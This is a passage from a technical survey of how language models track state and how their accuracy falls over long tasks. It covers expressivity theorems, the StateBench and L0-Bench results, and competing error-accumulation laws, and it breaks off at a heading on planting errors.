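The vector k selects a slot in the memory, v is the new content, and β sets how strongly to write it. The factor α lets old content fade. When β is 0 the slot stays the same, and when β is 1 the new content replaces the old, so a single layer can act as a flip-flop. The update multiplies the slot's old content by 1 − β, which is one of the update's eigenvalues. If β can go up to 2, this factor can reach −1, and each update with β = 2 then turns a stored 1 into −1 or back again, like a light switch.

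Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model without negative eigenvalues cannot track a light switch in exact arithmetic. Petty and colleagues got around this limit by rounding every product to two decimal places. In their example, an update changes the model's memory from (0.12, 0.15) to (0.11, 0.16), and applying the same update again changes it back. In exact arithmetic, the second application would change nothing. Whether a model can express a rule may therefore depend on how its hardware rounds.

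### Expressible rules and learned rules

Even if some setting of a model's parameters provably solves a task, training may not find that setting. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, asked which finite-state rules transformers learn from short strings well enough to apply them to longer ones. Earlier evidence suggested that these are the rules that can be written in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting how often something has happened so far. Yang and colleagues found an exact test for whether a finite-state rule can be written in C-RASP. Every rule made of latches can be, and so can the rule for tracking brackets nested to a limited depth. The flip-flop cannot, so even some cases of reassignment by value fall outside C-RASP.

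Finding the latest value of x is harder than it seems, because ordinary attention gives some weight to every earlier token. A slight preference for the latest assignment therefore counts for less as older assignments accumulate.

To check the theory, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on 125 patterns, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near perfect for patterns in C-RASP and usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols for the others. For each pattern, they picked the model settings that did best on the longest strings and plotted the best of several runs. The failures are strong evidence because they happened despite this selection, but the successes show what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

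Two of the patterns differ in only one block: strings in one consist of *ab* and *bbaa*, and strings in the other consist of *ab* and *aabb*. Transformers generalized to longer strings much better on the *bbaa* pattern, a difference that a tester probably wouldn't have predicted from the rules alone. The *aabb* pattern is harder because it contains a flip-flop. Whenever a *b* would complete a block, reading *ba* leaves the string one letter into a new block, and reading *baab* leaves it one letter short of completing *aabb*. The two sequences act as resets, so only the latest one matters. The *bbaa* pattern has no such pair of sequences.

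### Why written steps help

These limits apply to a model that answers immediately after reading a sequence. When a transformer writes text before answering, it runs through all its layers again for each token, and everything it has written becomes part of its input. If it writes down the state after each update, it only has to apply one update at a time to the latest written state, and the amount of sequential computation grows with the length of the sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer can track every finite-state rule if the number of written steps is proportional to the input length.

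In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026), of the company Attractor Dynamics, measured how much writing out intermediate steps helps. Lee gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B sequences of rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, the model found the correct state after two rearrangements in 3 of 100 cases, and it usually repeated the last rearrangement as its answer. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it was right in 96 of 100. It also got every sequence of 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements right, writing about 230 to 250 tokens for each one.

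Lee also wrote documents in which five people swap rooms 100, 300 or 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all five 1,000-swap documents by thinking. It used a median of 3,092 thinking tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap at every length, which is the proportional growth that the theory assumes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also solved all five, and GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four. Enough written steps make a solution possible, but a model still has to carry them out correctly, and the other five models solved one or none even with thinking enabled.

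The theorem about TC0 cannot explain why Qwen failed on two rearrangements. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs, and even a shallow network can store a table of that size. Nor does the theorem imply that a model must fail at 1,000. The result doesn't depend on how the updates are grouped, so a model can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 updates. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that transformers can express every finite-state rule if their depth grows with the logarithm of the length, as it would in this scheme. A model with enough layers for ten rounds could in principle track 1,000 swaps without outputting intermediate steps. The theorem establishes only that every fixed depth is too shallow for some length, which may be far longer than any tester would try.

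### How StateBench matches the four levels

A fair comparison between levels needs items that differ only in the kind of update, so StateBench's generator first writes a sequence at the hardest level and then rewrites its updates to produce the three easier versions. The hardest sequence mixes swaps, made with a temporary variable, and between 1 and 64 resets to new constants. In the following example, t is the temporary variable, the starting values are t = 1, x = 4 and y = 7, and additions are modulo 100.

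| Version | Updates | Final t, x, y |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by reference | `t = x`, `x = y`, `y = t` | 4, 7, 4 |
| Self-referential update | `t = t + 3`, `x = x + 3`, `y = y + 97` | 4, 7, 4 |
| Reassignment by value | `t = 4`, `x = 7`, `y = 4` | 4, 7, 4 |
| Fixed assignment | `t = 1`, `x = 4`, `y = 7` | 1, 4, 7 |

In the self-referential version, the generator replaces each copy with the addition that produces the same value. For reassignment by value, it writes the value directly. For fixed assignment, every update repeats the variable's starting value, so any mention of the variable gives the right answer.

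All four versions have the same number of variables, the same number of distinct values, and updates at the same points in the sequence. They differ in how far back a model has to look. The longest chain of dependent updates runs to about 32,000 with assignment by reference and 21,000 with self-referential updates, while the two easier versions have no such chains. The self-referential version also requires arithmetic that the others do not, so a model could fail it through arithmetic errors even if it tracks the updates correctly.

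Each StateBench item lists the right final state and four wrong ones, so guessing from the list scores 20%. Every item appears in six text versions, such as computer code and descriptions of people moving between rooms.

### Models trained on the task, and models that were not

Petty and colleagues first trained models with 275 million parameters directly on StateBench sequences of 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000 updates. Gated DeltaNet generalised perfectly at the three easier levels, with or without negative eigenvalues. Hybrids, which combine its layers with transformer layers, generalised perfectly or very nearly so at those levels.

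At the hardest level, Gated DeltaNet learned the training lengths perfectly. The version with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate up to roughly ten times those lengths, although in theory it can express the rule at any length. The version without them became less accurate as soon as sequences exceeded 256 updates.

The transformers did worse than the theory suggests. They learned fixed assignment and reassignment by value at the training lengths, but did not generalise fully to longer sequences, even for fixed assignment, which every transformer in the table above can express. Transformers without position information got worse immediately beyond 256 updates. Those with rotary position encoding, a common way of marking each token's position, held up until about ten times the training length. Neither kind fully learned assignment by reference, even on short sequences.

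Training on general text helps much less than training on the task itself. Petty and colleagues also tested open models trained on general text, including the transformer Olmo 3 and the hybrid Olmo Hybrid, each with 7 billion parameters. They reported each model's best score across the six renderings, which is a generous choice. Nearly all the models did well on fixed assignment. On reassignment by value, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and all models lost accuracy as inputs got longer.

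Every model scored at chance at every length when assignment was by reference. Olmo Hybrid's architecture can express the rule because it includes Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues, so its failure must come from what it learned.

### Frontier models on StateBench

Petty and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to write out the final state instead of choosing from a list, so chance accuracy was close to zero. All four did well on fixed assignment and reassignment by value. On self-referential updates and assignment by reference, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

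The paper does not report how much thinking the models could do. This matters because written steps lift the theoretical limit, and an output limit can cut answers short, as in Dai and Fan's counting test. Lee reran the two harder levels with known settings, using 30 items per condition. The inputs were about 32,000 tokens long for Opus and Sol, and 16,000 for Luna. The table gives the number of items out of 30.

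| Model and level | Correct with up to 16,384 output tokens | Cut off at that limit | Correct with up to 65,536 and high effort | Correct when a program applied the updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, self-referential | 17 | 13 | not tested | 29 |
| Opus 5.5, by reference | 4 | 24 | not tested | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, self-referential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, by reference | 0 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
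| GPT-6 Luna, self-referential | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, by reference | 2 | 0 | 2 | 29 |

Opus finished 17 of the 30 self-referential items and got all 17 right, so its score reflects the output limit rather than its ability to keep track. It finished too few of the assignment-by-reference items to support a conclusion. The two GPT-6 models nearly always finished but were nearly always wrong, and quadrupling the limit while also increasing effort barely helped.

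In the last column, the models only listed what each update did, and an ordinary program applied the updates in order. Almost every answer was then correct, so the models could read the individual updates and made their mistakes when combining them. The models also did well, with 24 to 30 items correct, when they could write and run code. Lee was testing his own method, on small samples from StateBench's public data rather than the items Petty and colleagues used, but his results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna agree with theirs.

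### Sensitivity as a measure of difficulty

The boundary between TC0 and NC1 falls between self-referential updates and assignment by reference. The frontier models' accuracy broke down one level earlier, when the task moved from reassignment by value to self-referential updates. The theorem therefore does not explain where they failed, and in any case it does not cover models that write out their steps.

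Petty and colleagues offer a measure that fits better, sensitivity, which is the share of an item's steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final answer. Changing almost any entry in a log of thermostat settings leaves the final setting the same, because a later entry replaces it, while changing any entry in a running score changes the total. In theory, as sequences get longer, this share shrinks towards zero for aperiodic rules but not for periodic ones.

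StateBench's items follow this division. Median sensitivity is 0.08 for both fixed assignment and reassignment by value, 0.76 for self-referential updates and 0.75 for assignment by reference. Petty and colleagues found both very low and very high sensitivities in ordinary Python functions.

Sensitivity also varies within a level, because a late reset makes much of the earlier history irrelevant. On sequences with assignment by reference, the directly trained models did worse when sensitivity was higher, including models that had learned the task at its training lengths. Two items with the same rule and step count can therefore differ in difficulty.

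Petty and colleagues trained models on sequences in order of increasing sensitivity. This order made almost no difference to Gated DeltaNet, the hybrids or the transformers without position information. Transformers with rotary position encoding improved slightly, but only at the lengths they had trained on.

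## How accuracy falls as the rule is applied more often

Theorems about what a transformer can express do not predict how quickly its accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. The simplest prediction assumes that the model does each step correctly with the same probability p, that an error at one step does not affect the others, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The probability that it gets all n steps right is then pⁿ.

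### The constant-error law

Under this law, task accuracy falls to a chosen level s when pⁿ = s. Taking logarithms gives the horizon length, n = ln(s)/ln(p). The table shows roughly how many steps a task can have before accuracy falls to 90%, 50% or 10%.

| Step accuracy p | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 105 | 693 | 2,301 |
| 0.9999 | 1,054 | 6,931 | 23,025 |

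When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a single-step test, but it makes the horizon ten times longer.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that short benchmarks can hide progress. For the horizon to grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Progress on single steps appears to slow while task length keeps doubling. Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to make a pessimistic argument in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", since pⁿ approaches zero as n grows for any p below 1.

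The formula can also be used to estimate step accuracy from a measured horizon. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest running sum that each model could complete in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5 would make at most about one error in 9,400 steps and Claude about one in 1,900. A test of 100 single steps would most likely find no errors from either model, and therefore no difference between them.

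### When steps affect one another

Real accuracy can be higher or lower than pⁿ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats pⁿ only as a baseline and classifies a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or unrecoverable. A contaminated run can become clean again if the model detects the error in time. If a model makes an error at 1% of steps but repairs three out of four before they do lasting damage, only 0.25% of steps lead to failure, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 277. Repairs improve scores based on the final result, but not scores that count the steps before the first error.

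Accuracy also rises above the baseline when items differ in difficulty. Suppose half the items have a step accuracy of 99.9% and the other half 98.1%, which averages 99%. After 100 steps, the model completes 90% of the easier items and 15% of the harder ones, or 53% overall. If step accuracy were 99% on every item, it would complete 37%. Errors are equally frequent in both cases, but in the mixed set more of them fall on items the model would have failed anyway.

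If steps get harder as the task goes on, accuracy falls faster than it would at a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy in the running sum declined over the task, partly through self-conditioning, the effect of a model's own earlier errors. Task accuracy for Qwen3-32B, the best model they tested without thinking, fell below 50% within 15 steps. At a constant error rate, the model would have had to get about one step in 22 wrong from the start, but its first step was almost always right. A forecast based on the first step alone would therefore be far too high.

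### A sharper fall on three tasks

In a paper first released in November 2025 and since revised, Hou and colleagues tested the constant-error law on five models. They used the letter-shifting task described earlier, addition of two numbers with the same number of digits, and multiplication of Pauli strings, which are sequences of operators from quantum mechanics.

A Pauli string consists of the letters I, X, Y and Z. To multiply two strings, a model combines the letters at each position using a small table. X times Y gives Z with a factor of i, the square root of −1, while Y times X gives Z with a factor of −i. The model also has to multiply the factors together. For example, XY times YX gives ZZ, and the two factors cancel because i × −i = 1. The model can work out each letter of the result separately, as in letter shifting, but the overall factor needs state tracking.

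The table below gives the length at which each model got half its answers entirely right. The letter-shifting results are for a 13-letter alphabet, and a Pauli answer counts as right only if both the letters and the factor are correct.

| Model | Letter shifting | Addition (digits) | Pauli strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
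| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |

A model's horizon on one rule is a poor guide to its horizon on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro could add numbers of more than 300 digits but could shift only about 20 letters before going wrong, even though shifting involves no carrying. Models may have had much more practice at arithmetic, and random letters may also split awkwardly into tokens. With an alphabet of only four letters, Gemini 2.5 Pro's halfway point dropped to 12. Strings from a small alphabet contain more repeated stretches, which Wen and colleagues found make copying harder.

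The absolute lengths depend partly on the set-up, because Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt. A model shifting 20 letters per problem was writing about 200 in its reply. Outcomes within a reply were also correlated, especially on Pauli strings, so Hou and colleagues widened their margins of error.

Counting different alphabets and the two ways of grading Pauli strings separately gives 19 accuracy curves. Under the constant-error law, the logarithm of accuracy falls in a straight line as the task gets longer, but in all 19 curves it fell increasingly fast. To compare laws, Hou and colleagues used a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The constant-error law scored worse by between 35 and about 1,600 points, and statisticians usually regard a gap of ten as strong evidence.

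### An error rate that grows with length

The law that Hou and colleagues adopt is

accuracy = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where N is the length, β₀ is the error rate on a task of one step, and α sets how quickly the rate grows as the task gets longer. If α is 1, the law reduces to constant errors. The fitted values of α lie between 1.003 and 1.10, but even a value close to 1 has a large effect when raised to a high power. The table compares constant errors with α = 1.01, using β₀ = 0.0005 for both.

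| Length | Constant errors | α = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 95% | 87% |
| 200 | 90% | 48% |
| 300 | 86% | 5% |

A ten-step test could not distinguish these models. Accuracy falls to 50% after 1,386 steps for the model with a constant error rate, and after 197 steps for the other model.

Hou and colleagues use the symbol N* for the length at which accuracy collapses, but they define it in two ways. Every length they report is the point at which accuracy falls to 50%. Their approximation, 1 + log(1/β₀)/log α, instead gives the length at which the error rate per step reaches one. In the example above, that is 765 steps rather than 197, and accuracy at 765 steps is exp(−765), which is effectively zero. Anyone who uses the approximation with the fitted parameters will greatly overestimate how long a task the model can do.

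Three other two-parameter laws fit about as well. One adds a term in N² to the exponent, another is an S-shaped logistic curve, and the third is a stretched exponential, exp(−(N/N₀)^γ). A γ above 1 makes accuracy fall more steeply than it would with a constant error rate. The stretched exponential scored best on 14 curves, Hou and colleagues' own law on three, and the logistic curve on two. The choice of law shifted the point where accuracy falls to 50% by at most 15%. The data show that errors become more frequent in longer tasks and roughly where accuracy collapses, but they do not determine the formula for the decline.

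Hou and colleagues also use a model from the physics of magnets, in which the correctness of each position has a random effect on the correctness of every other position. The number of pairs grows with the square of the answer's length, so their combined disturbance eventually overwhelms the prompt's influence, which grows only in proportion to length. This produces a cliff in accuracy, but only because they assume each pair interacts just as strongly in a long answer as in a short one. If the interaction weakens with length in the way physicists usually assume, the cliff disappears. They accept that the mechanism is still unresolved.

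Splitting a task gives more direct evidence, because it should raise accuracy if the error rate grows with length but not if the rate is constant. If every step had the same probability p of being correct, doing 200 steps in two halves would not help, since p¹⁰⁰ × p¹⁰⁰ = p²⁰⁰. In the example with α = 1.01, splitting the 200 steps in half would raise accuracy from 48% to 77%.

Hou and colleagues tried this on Pauli strings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% point rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less because it made mistakes when recombining the pieces. Even when every piece was correct, it combined them correctly only 82% of the time with two pieces and 76% with three.

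### Small errors that add up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, begin with a possible cause rather than the shape of the curve. In their example, a model asked for 9627541239 + 2928938366 answered 12556479065. The correct sum is 12556479605, so the model's only error was swapping two digits.

At each step of an addition, a model needs to attend to only two digits and a carry. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting errors add up as the text gets longer. The model's last layer converts its internal result, a vector, into the nearest token. Small errors don't change the output because the right token is still the nearest, but once the total error passes a threshold, the model outputs a wrong token.

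Accuracy is then the probability that the largest deviation during an answer stays below the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli divide the deviation into q directions, which they interpret as roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. They assume that the deviation in each direction follows a bell curve across different inputs, and that the width of this curve grows in proportion to the task's complexity c. For their tasks, c is a length such as the number of digits or list entries. This gives

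accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures how large the noise is compared with the threshold. The function γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1) e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral continued to infinity, so the ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

With q = 2 the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). For r = 0.0001, fewer than one answer in a billion would be wrong at c = 20. Accuracy then falls to 98% at c = 50, 63% at c = 100 and 22% at c = 200. The formula therefore predicts almost perfect accuracy up to a certain length and a rapid decline beyond it.

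Far beyond that length, accuracy declines more slowly. When y is small, e^(−t) is close to 1 over the whole range of the integral, so γ(x, y) is close to y^x/x. Since x is q/2 and y is proportional to 1/c², accuracy is proportional to (1/c²)^(q/2), or 1/c^q. With q = 2, doubling the length divides accuracy by about four, from 6.1% at c = 400 to 1.6% at c = 800. The paper's main text gives an exponent twice as large, but the derivation in its appendix agrees with 1/c^q. The model still gets some very long items right because their deviations happen to be small in every direction.

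### Where the threshold formula fits and fails

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each length, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All three models could think before answering. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number by one list entry and adding another
- choosing list entries with the largest sum, without taking two neighbours
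- writing out the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle
- adding two decimal numbers by any method
- adding two decimal numbers by a prescribed method
- adding two binary numbers
- multiplying 7869 by a longer number

The prompts for the neighbours task and the Tower of Hanoi included a complete procedure. Accuracy still fell along the predicted curve, which Raju and Netrapalli consider evidence against the claim that reasoning collapses on long puzzles.

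The formula fits most combinations of task and model well, but the curves have very different shapes. On repeated multiplication and addition, the fitted q is about 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By these fits, Flash's accuracy falls to 50% at about 104 steps and to about 0.2% at twice that length. Pro's accuracy falls to 50% at about 196 steps and to about 25% at twice that length. The task and its possible wrong answers were the same for both models, so q cannot simply be the number of wrong answers a task allows.

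The formula did not fit the results at all when Gemini 2.5 Pro was free to add decimal numbers by any method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model changed its method with the length of the numbers, which would break their assumption that one set of slightly wrong parameters explains every length. The formula did fit when they prescribed a seven-step method, in which the model split the numbers into digits, reversed and paired them, added each pair, dealt with the carries and put the result back together. Their prompt avoided the word "addition" so that the model would not fall back on a method it had learned.

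This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the new prompt also made the model write out many more intermediate results. The fitted q was only 0.56, and roughly half a direction of error is hard to interpret.

Raju and Netrapalli's choice of how fast errors grow with length also weakens the case for interpreting q as a number of wrong tokens. If errors from different tokens add up in the same direction, the typical deviation grows in proportion to length. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the deviation grows only with the square root of length. Both versions fit equally well on average, and a growth rate between them fits very slightly better. Raju and Netrapalli chose the first because it gives small values of q, which are easier to interpret as a number of wrong tokens, so the small values are not independent evidence for that interpretation.

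If attention to the wrong tokens causes the errors, labelling each token should reduce them. Raju and Netrapalli tested this by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, so that every digit came with a power of x showing its place. By their fitted values, the length at which multiplication accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. This new prompt too asked for more written steps, which may explain some of the gain.

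### A curve that looks like constant errors

In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) found a decline that looks much more like the constant-error law. Their benchmark describes a maze in sentences such as "Room A1 and B1 are connected by an open door." A model has to write the moves that take Bob to Alice, collecting keys for locked doors on the way. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the shortest route exactly.

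For mazes of 40 by 40 rooms with two keys, Ramezanali and colleagues fitted accuracy with exp(−L/L₀), where L is the number of actions. This is equivalent to the constant-error law, in which every step has the same chance of being correct, here exp(−1/L₀). L₀ ranged from 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B to 85.7 for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. By this fit, Llama gets about 54% of steps right and its overall accuracy falls to 50% at about 1 action, while Gemini gets about 98.8% of steps right and falls to 50% at about 59 actions.

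Ramezanali and colleagues saw roughly straight lines on a logarithmic plot and suggested that errors may be partly independent, but their fitting method is poorly suited to testing this. It draws a preliminary line, then gives less weight to points far from it, so departures from the law count for less in the final fit. Lengths at which a model never succeeded also cannot enter the fit without some adjustment, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The researchers did not compare this law with any others.

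The paper's own data on where errors occur are inconsistent with a constant error rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more likely to make an early error in a long problem than in a short one. For example, an error at step 5 was substantially more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. If the risk of error were the same at every step, the number of steps remaining would make no difference. The mazes were the same size in both cases, so the longer problems did not have much longer descriptions.

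Ramezanali and colleagues conclude that models struggle with the complexity of the whole problem from the start. But a maze requires planning as well as execution. To choose the right door at step 5, a model has to know where the route leads, which is harder when the goal is 75 moves away. In a running sum, step 5 is the same addition whether the list has 20 words or 80. If early errors also became more common in longer running sums, planning could not be the explanation.

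### Choosing between the laws

Hou et al. and Raju and Netrapalli agree that errors at different steps are not independent, but their laws predict very different results away from the 50% point. In the table below, every law gives 50% at 100 steps. The settings are illustrative and do not come from a particular model: α is 1.01, the exponent of the stretched exponential is 2, and q is 2.

| Law | 25 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps | 800 steps |
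|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant errors | 84% | 71% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Error rate growing with length | 92% | 81% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Stretched exponential | 96% | 84% | 6% | 0.002% | 0% |
| Threshold formula | 99.998% | 94% | 16% | 4% | 1% |

The threshold formula's curve is the flattest at first and ends with the highest accuracy, above even the constant-error law's. Under the law of Hou and colleagues, accuracy falls to almost zero by 400 steps. A test with 100 items of that length would usually be enough to tell these two examples apart, because the threshold formula predicts about four correct answers, with only about a 1% chance of none, while the law of Hou and colleagues predicts none.

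Accuracy on short tasks matters more to someone who needs reliable results. With these settings, accuracy falls to 99% after about 1 step under a constant error rate, 4 under the growing error rate, 12 under the stretched exponential and 39 under the threshold formula. A 50% horizon is therefore not enough to determine how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable. Measuring that length requires many short items, because 100 items are too few to tell 99% accuracy from 97%.

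A few successes on very long items would not prove the threshold formula right, because a mixture of easy and hard items also produces a long tail. Running the same items many times would help show why the successes occur. In Raju and Netrapalli's account, the deviation depends on the input, so a model should succeed on the same items each time. If it succeeded on different items from run to run, chance during generation would be a better explanation. Recording the position of the first error would also show whether the error rate rises as a model proceeds or is higher from the start in longer tasks.

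Some of this work needs no new experiments, because both groups have published their data and anyone can fit each law to the other group's results. The two datasets overlap on Gemini 2.5 Flash adding decimal numbers, where they disagree on the number of digits at which accuracy falls to 50%, a more basic matter than the shape of the curve. Hou and colleagues put it at 79, while Raju and Netrapalli's fitted values put it at about 20. The two tests used different prompts, with different numbers of problems in each, and may have used different thinking settings. A fitted curve describes a model with a particular prompt and settings, so its parameters may not carry over to another test.

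There may also be no single law for how accuracy falls. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) returns to his word-replacement test and separates three kinds of error that his earlier score had mixed or missed: losing the place in the text, replacing a word wrongly, and changing a word that has no rule. For each of seven models, he fits a separate curve to each kind of error. For some kinds of load, even the form of the curve differs between models. An overall accuracy curve combines these different declines, so a formula could fit it well without describing any of them.

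Kutomanov also found that the spread in difficulty between items changes as the load increases, which alters the shape of an average curve even if the typical item follows a simple law. The size of this spread affects estimates for a 95% success rate but not for 50%, so he now defines instruction capacity at 50% instead of 95%. Under the new definition, the seven models have capacities between 10 and 36 rules. GPT-4o mini is one of them, so its capacity at the easier 50% level is now lower than the 37 to 38 rules he had calculated at 95%.

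## Experiments that change one condition at a time

By step 100 of a running sum, a model has read more text, written more answers and probably made more mistakes than by step 10. Fitting a curve to accuracy cannot show which of these differences causes the errors, so a researcher has to change one and hold the rest fixed.

A simple rule with a computable answer lets researchers change one condition at a time. Suppose that a model's running total after 99 words is 212 and the next word is worth 7. A researcher can edit the model's last reply to read 215, and a program can still compute the correct next total, 222. The word, the dictionary and the length of the conversation stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the edit. An essay doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because a false claim inserted on page two would change what page three should say, and someone would have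 to judge each version separately.

### Tracing programs of different lengths

L0-Bench, which Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA released in March 2025, tests how well a model traces programs. The model writes out every line that a small Python function executes, with the new value of any variable that changes. If a line removes the last item of the list [9, 3, 7], for example, the model has to write the line number and [9, 3]. Sun and colleagues sorted the items into four groups of 500 by trace length and tested 20 models. The table gives the percentage of traces that some of these models got entirely right.

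| Model | 13 steps on average | 80 steps | 164 steps | 246 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 98.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 87.8 |
| o1, thinking | 96.6 | 97.4 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek R1, thinking | 98.1 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| o3-mini, thinking | 98.8 | 67.2 | 46.2 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.8 | 76.4 | 74.2 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.2 | 61.7 | 59.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

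These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the way accuracy fell as traces got longer is more informative. Llama 3.1 405B scored 77% on the shortest traces. If it made errors at a constant rate, it would have scored less than 1% on the longest, but it scored 54%. For o3-mini, the same calculation predicts about 80% on the longest traces, but it scored 30%. Sun and colleagues noticed that o3-mini, like GPT-4o, often left out steps, typically the last check of a loop's condition before the loop ends.

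The groups differ in the programs they contain as well as in trace length. No program has more than 50 lines, so a 246-step trace must repeat some lines many times. The tenth pass through a loop may be easier for a model than ten unrelated operations, which could explain Llama's slow decline. One thinking model with 70 billion parameters did better on the 80-step traces (72%) than on the 13-step ones (54%).

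Steps also vary in difficulty. In a side test where the only operation was reading an item from a list, GPT-4o averaged 5.2 correct steps out of 5.3 with lists of 5 to 10 numbers, but only 3.2 correct steps with lists of 50 to 55. Sun and colleagues could draw firmer conclusions when they kept the programs fixed and changed the prompt or the way the model had to answer.

### Adding worked examples

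Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B with 2 to 64 worked examples of the same program, doubling the number each time.

| Average steps in the trace | Accuracy with 2 examples | Best accuracy | Examples at the best accuracy | Input tokens at the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 49.1% | 75.5% | 32 | 9,500 |
| 80 | 32.4% | 55.3% | 32 | 30,000 |
| 164 | 28.1% | 46.6% | 16 | 32,000 |
| 246 | 28.0% | 38.6% | 8 | 27,000 |

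Extra examples helped every group at first. In the three groups with longer traces, accuracy peaked when the input reached about 30,000 tokens, whether that took 32 examples or 8. The limit therefore seems to depend on the total length of the input, even though the model's context window holds 128,000 tokens. Every example was relevant, so irrelevant material cannot explain the decline, but dozens of nearly identical traces may still confuse a model by giving it many wrong places to copy from.

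Qwen2.5 32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did much worse when the examples traced other programs. When Sun and colleagues deleted the program and left only its examples, the Qwen model still got some traces right. A correct trace therefore does not prove that the model executed the program, because the model can sometimes infer the pattern from the examples alone.

### Voting

Majority voting means generating several answers and keeping the most common one. With 31 answers per item, voting raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 42% to 55% and the thinking model QwQ-32B's from 87% to 96%. Sun and colleagues tried up to 1,024 answers per item with two Qwen models and found little gain beyond 32 to 64.

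Voting removes only the mistakes that vary from one answer to the next. If Llama had a 42% chance of being right on each item and its wrong traces rarely matched one another, the vote would almost always be right. The modest gain means that on many items the model seldom succeeds or keeps producing the same wrong trace. For 86% of the items, however, at least one of the 31 traces was right, so the model was capable of solving most of them.

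Llama generated its traces without randomness. They differed because Sun and colleagues drew new worked examples each time from a pool of 64. Whether the model solved an item therefore depended partly on which examples it saw.

Voting helped even less with the running sum. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B vote at every turn, with enough answers to match the number of tokens it would have used for written reasoning. Accuracy rose only slightly, much less than with written reasoning.

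### The running sum over many turns

Every step of the running sum is the same operation, whereas later steps in a program can require new kinds of work. In the basic version, each step takes one turn of the conversation, in which the model receives one word from the dictionary and replies with only the new total. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, on 100 sequences each.

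Sinha and colleagues tested parts of the task separately to see why models that began nearly perfect became less accurate as the conversation went on. Models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a word's value, or only had to add two new numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when each message gave the number directly and the model had to add it to its last total. It declined fastest in the full task, where the model had to look up values while keeping a total.

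Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones. Greater knowledge, the usual explanation for the advantage of size, cannot account for this because the prompt supplies everything the model needs to know. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain redundant circuits whose errors cancel out. Voting among a smaller model's answers did not reproduce the advantage, so any redundancy must work differently from a simple vote.

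### Planting errors in the history

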